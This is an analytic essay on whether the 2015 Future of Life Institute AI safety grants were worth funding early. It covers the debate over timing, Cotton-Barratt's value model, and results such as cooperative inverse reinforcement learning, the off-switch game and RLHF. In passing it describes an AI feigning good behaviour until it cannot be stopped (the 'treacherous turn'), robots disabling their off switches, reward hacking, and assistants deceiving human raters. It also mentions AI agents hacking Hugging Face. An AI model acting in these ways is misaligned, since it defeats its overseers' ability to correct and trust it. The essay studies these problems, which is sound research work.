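Supporters of direct research in 2015 had to explain why later researchers, with more capable systems to study, could not do it better. Alexander's main reason was that those systems might mislead them. An AI that people can easily switch off will do best by behaving as they want, whatever its goal. If its goal is to cure cancer, it will look for medicines. Once nobody can stop it, it may find that killing everyone would end cancer faster. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". Alexander compared it to heroin, which animals never evolved a defence against because none could make it before humans did. Tests on the weaker system would not reveal the problem, so researchers would have to work it out from theory.

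Theorists in 2015 had even less to test their ideas on than later researchers would, which weakens this argument. A well-behaved AI may be poor evidence about a more capable one, but having no AI to study is hardly better. Experience since then also counts against the idea that every sign of danger will come too late. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could still stop them and study what had gone wrong. A later system could still hide its aims, but researchers would have this incident to learn from first.

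Another reason not to wait was the speed at which AI might improve. Alexander pointed out that a human-level AI running a hundred times faster than a person would do a day's thinking in about fifteen minutes. An intelligence explosion might then take only months or even days, leaving no time for research before AI surpassed humans. GiveWell cited the slower precedent of chess programs, which took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. That precedent is weaker for an AI that can do AI research, because chess programs did not write their own successors.

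The economist Robin Hanson thinks the case for urgency depends on a sudden leap of this kind, which he considers unlikely. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he wrote that such a leap, known in slang as "foom", was still the main reason to worry about AI risk now. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he observed that the leading systems had similar abilities and were improving gradually. He asked why early work on controlling AI should be especially valuable if no project was likely to shoot ahead of the rest. A reply to Hanson, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, points out that Paul Christiano, who held one of the FLI grants, considered a sudden leap fairly unlikely but still thought the research was urgent. These two views are compatible if the signs that justify starting the research have already appeared.

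Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and Hanson's long-standing opponent in this debate, argued in 2017 that no sign would ever persuade everyone. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Fire alarms work because they make leaving socially acceptable, and Yudkowsky thought that AI would have no equivalent. Even the inventors of a technology may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

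This is a good argument against waiting for everyone to agree, but a funder could instead decide in advance to start spending when AI passes a particular test. Yudkowsky himself complained that people who wanted to wait never produced such a schedule. His prediction about agreement has held up well, since experts now disagree even about whether human-level AI already exists. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord mentions a *Nature* article from February which argued that the best existing AI already counts as artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI. Ord would set the bar higher.

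Hanson gave his full case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now won't be available then, so spending now needs a compelling reason. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late and doubted that anything large had to be arranged in advance. Money left unspent can also earn interest. At 3 per cent a year above inflation, Musk's $10 million would have grown to about $14 million by 2026. That gain is modest, so most of the benefit of waiting would have to come from better knowledge.

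Hanson's argument is weakest for experienced researchers, who are harder to save up than money. It also applies less strongly to the 2015 grants than to the much larger effort that followed, since Hanson wrote in 2022 that he did not mind groups with relatively small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt's attempt to model the question

Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* that Cotton-Barratt planned to use his FLI grant to model the value of extra work under different dates and designs for human-level AI. He would estimate nearsightedness from the record of past attempts to prepare for future problems, and then recommend what the field should fund.

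His 2015 technical report, which does not mention the grant, already had a simple version. It compares a little extra work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "soon" to probability of "later" | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
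| Relevance of present work if AI comes soon to its relevance if AI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work done before AI arrives, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

If present work does not affect how much others do in future, the first three ratios give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work aimed at early AI is then about three times as valuable, because fewer people will ever have the chance to do it. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially and a 1 per cent boost today makes it permanently 1 per cent larger. Only the first and last ratios then matter, giving 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

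He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might be neglecting the chance of early AI. His guesses hardly support a firmer conclusion, since combining the lowest ones in the first calculation gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. But the model shows a weakness in the argument from distance, because a funder in 2015 could agree with Ng that human-level AI was probably far off and still pay for direct research in case such AI came by 2035.

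The FLI project produced a way of thinking more than a set of answers. Cotton-Barratt (2017) said that his talk, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, would "focus on framing, not answers". He advised comparing two scenarios by multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of the difference that work could make in each. If late AI is four times as likely as early AI, but a year's work would do ten times as much good in the early case, the early case outweighs the late one by 2.5 to 1.

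In a talk on AI strategy the same year, Cotton-Barratt (2017) recommended that the field spread its work over several possible arrival dates for AI, while most individual projects aimed at one. If AI was 10 to 25 years away, there was time to build careers and academic fields. For more distant scenarios, he would often build institutions and leave the concrete problems to later researchers who could see them more clearly. Ord had recommended something similar three years earlier. Neither the slides nor the talk included an estimate of nearsightedness.

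One example from the project shows how hard such a figure would be to estimate. Kumar describes researchers who spend years making deep neural networks safe, only to find that human-level AI uses a completely different design. According to the article, a different design was likely. But the leading systems of 2026 are deep neural networks, so the subject that looked risky to study would have been one of the safest choices.

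Ord returned to timing in *Broad Timelines*. His median forecast for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks that governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that safety researchers may do too little work that takes five years or more to pay off. His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that such AI arrives first at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He also recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

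In 2014 Ord wanted most direct research to wait. In 2026 he wrote that safety and governance were probably more neglected than they would be later. He said this made direct work more valuable at that point, sometimes by enough to outweigh the risk that a slow project would finish too late. The same reasoning would have applied more strongly in 2015, when the field was far smaller. But his original objection would also have been stronger then, because researchers knew much less about the systems they were trying to make safe.

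## What the grants produced and whether early work stayed useful

By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check some of the predictions both sides made in 2015. A grant was worthwhile if the research helped with later AI systems, or if it drew in people who went on to help with them. Either way, the grant should be credited only with what would not have happened without it. A paper's acknowledgements show who funded the work, but not whether the researchers would have done it anyway.

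### The funder's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. Its output figures came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* lists the number of workshops funded by the grants as 15, so most of the 87 were other events. Its list of publications includes a technical report by Nick Bostrom and a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), neither of which is a peer-reviewed paper.

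Open Philanthropy's judgements of the projects were more informative than these totals.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 8 | Run by people in the effective altruism movement, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
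| 6 | On policy and strategy; some might well have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them |
| 2 | The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer school, which it later funded itself |

If no project belongs to two groups, eight of the 37 projects were not assessed. The review also covered the roughly eight projects that fell below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy added money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

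Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also left out most of the names to protect reputations, which makes the judgements hard for others to check. The review was not independent either. Many of the opinions came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had co-written the paper on research priorities, and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

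According to the review, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers described their existing work as safety research and then carried on as before. FLI's list shows how hard this is to detect. It includes papers on hash functions for estimating probabilities and on differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics without exposing individuals. FLI linked these papers to verification and security, which were on its agenda, but computer scientists had been studying hash functions and differential privacy for years. The size of the grants adds to the doubt, because many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy thought one graduate student would cost. Grants that small could hardly have paid for a new line of research on their own.

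### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell's grant, which built on inverse reinforcement learning, led to a theory that researchers are still developing. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. To capture this, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked out the cooperative game that Russell had proposed. The human and the robot are both rewarded according to how well the result meets the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, so the robot gains by learning them and the human gains by teaching them.

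People may need to act differently when teaching than when working alone. In an example from the paper, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot assumes people act this way, it learns only that θ is above 0.5. With all values equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. The total value is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each to signal near-indifference, and the robot responds to the signal by making 50 of each, the total is 51.

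Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, then applied the idea to the shutdown problem. The robot has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide. Let U be the plan's value to the human, which the robot does not know. A human who always chooses correctly will allow the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth

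E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The right-hand side is the best that the robot can do without asking. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6.

This incentive shrinks if people make mistakes. When the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 40 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan waits only if e is below 5 per cent. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot would also ignore a competent adult, so the solution depends on the robot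 having the right amount of uncertainty. They also warn that a robot with other ways to learn about people's preferences might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also allow for human error and confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want.

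FLI was one of several funders of both 2016 papers. Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science, also funded the second.

For years researchers could solve such "assistance games" only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helped a player build a house without seeing the plan, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs were possible. A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The paper's method learned to predict the player's actions and the rewards separately, then searched ahead for useful moves. In simulation, it cut the number of actions a player needed from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out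 of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, left language models for future work. The theory is also at an early stage. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for games that the same two players repeat many times, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. Ten years after the first paper, assistance games are not yet a standard way to train the leading AI systems.

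### Learning from human judgements

The usual method for general AI assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one of the FLI grantees, Paul Christiano, did much to make it practical. In experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

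P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

For example, if the first clip scores one point more than the second, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 73 per cent. A second network then learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Writing a reward for backflips by hand would have been hard. Developers later used the same method on language models, with written answers in place of video clips.

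FLI contributed little to this directly, if anything. Christiano had moved to OpenAI, and the paper acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind but does not mention FLI. Other researchers had taught machines from human comparisons before 2015, and Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as making the approach work at a much larger scale. They noted that it could count as a special case of Russell's game where the human can only state preferences, but this connection does not show that one idea came from the other.

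Christiano's FLI project resembles the later method, since both predict a person's judgement instead of asking for it every time. The difficulty he foresaw with complex work remains. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people who rate an assistant's answers can be fooled into approving unhelpful ones, which rewards the assistant for deceiving them.

FLI did pay for Christiano's part in another influential paper. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose five problems that they thought researchers could already test in experiments:

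- side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is quicker;
- reward hacking, such as the robot switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess;
- oversight when people can check only a small part of what a system does;
- safe exploration, so that a robot trying out ways to mop does not put a wet mop in an electrical socket;
- changes of setting, such as a move from an office to a factory.

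*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. Andrew Ng had made a similar complaint, but the paper concluded that researchers should start work at once. Its list of problems is still a useful description of what can go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the list as standard, though it compares three of the problems with real cases and finds difficulties that the original definitions do not adequately cover. Christiano was one of the original paper's six authors, however, and the others, who worked at Google, OpenAI and Stanford, would probably have written something similar without his $50,000 grant.

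### Reliability and formal models

Percy Liang at Stanford received one of the larger near-term grants, for work on systems that can detect when they are likely to fail. "What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" he asked in an interview with Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*. He wanted a program asked about a painkiller dose to say that it does not know rather than make a dangerous guess. One paper from the project describes a method that considers every model that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. On a set of questions about American geography, every answer the method gave was correct, but it left some questions unanswered. The method guarantees correct answers only under assumptions about the task that are much harder to meet in open-ended conversation.

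In a second paper, Liang and his student Jacob Steinhardt estimated a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, also describes the project's work on influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how much a single training example affects a particular prediction. Researchers have since applied them to large language models. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) cites several such studies, along with one that calls influence functions in deep learning "fragile". Influence functions are the grants' best example of a technique that transferred to language models, but researchers use them mainly to study models. The work also came from a near-term project, so it does little to support the case for studying superintelligence early.

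MIRI's work was much further from the AI of the time. The best-known result on FLI's list is "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm works like a betting market in which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. MIRI hoped the method would help a machine reason about successors whose behaviour it could not prove safe. But the algorithm needs far too much computing power to be practical, and developers do not use it to train or control language models.

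Another MIRI paper proposed "quantilizers", which take a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and pick at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always choosing the action with the highest score. If an ordinary action does expected harm c, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q, even if the scores are badly wrong. With q at 10 per cent, the limit is ten times the expected harm of an ordinary action. Developers now often penalise language models during training for moving too far from their original behaviour, which serves a similar purpose, but this practice grew out of other work on reinforcement learning.

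MIRI's formal work on shutdown had begun before the grants. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, its 2015 model could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The FLI grant was partly meant to improve on this. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. This judgement concerned the whole field and does not show that the formal models were worthless, but it makes them hard to cite as useful preparation.

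### Careers, institutions and the rest of the money

The largest visible follow-up to Russell's grant was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which he leads. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, about 16 times his FLI award. At least three of the centre's eight founding investigators (Russell, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman) held FLI grants. By the time of its 2022 progress report, the centre had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and about 30 other researchers.

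But Open Philanthropy gave its own reasons for the grant. It thought Russell was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and it had discussed supporting him several times. It mentioned the FLI award only in a list of his other funding. The smaller FLI grant may have helped by giving him students and early results to show. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) reports that about 20 doctoral students took his course on the subject in spring 2016 and that weekly meetings followed. Even so, he would quite possibly have founded the centre without FLI.

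The same doubt applies to other grantees' careers. After his doctorate Christiano went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models, and by 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center, according to Filan (2021). However, he had worked with MIRI before the FLI grant, so the grant did not bring him into the field. Dario Amodei was already advising Open Philanthropy when he joined the review panel. Steinhardt organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in 2016 with the programme's support. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field, but he was also one of its technical advisers. His later work with Liang had other funders, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows.

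The grants' effect on American research agencies is even less certain. An NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include wording similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part. It also suspected a link between the publicity around the grants and a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

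Some of the $4 million that FLI had kept back probably went to a second competition in 2018, which awarded about $2 million to ten researchers, this time specifically for work on the safety of human-level AI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, also contributed, so the round used at most about half of the reserve. The rest is hard to trace in FLI's accounts. In 2016, for example, FLI spent $2.6 million, 84 per cent of it on AI research, but did not separate Musk's money from that of other donors.

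### Whether the research had to wait for modern systems

Supporters can argue that a few successes justify a programme of this size. Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate under Russell and now runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, says in a talk called *AGI Safety* that the early theory was very important, even though no system of the time came close to showing the problems it described. He says many of those problems became more concrete after 2016, as leading AI companies set up safety teams and academics took more interest.

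The same history supports the critics' view equally well. If the problems became concrete only when better systems arrived, researchers could have waited and studied them directly in those systems. Assistance games are the best example. Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a game-playing method that DeepMind published in 2017, so nobody could have obtained their Minecraft result in 2015, however much FLI had paid. The 2016 theory did give them a precise problem to solve, but nobody knows how long a later team would have needed to develop that theory themselves.

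Learning from human feedback became a standard method for language models, but Christiano and colleagues developed it on Atari games and simulated robots, years before capable chatbots existed. Useful alignment research therefore did not have to wait for AI close to human level. But it did need deep learning, which existed in 2015 and was the stated subject of only two of FLI's 37 grants. FLI might have achieved more that year by funding more experiments on the neural networks of the day.
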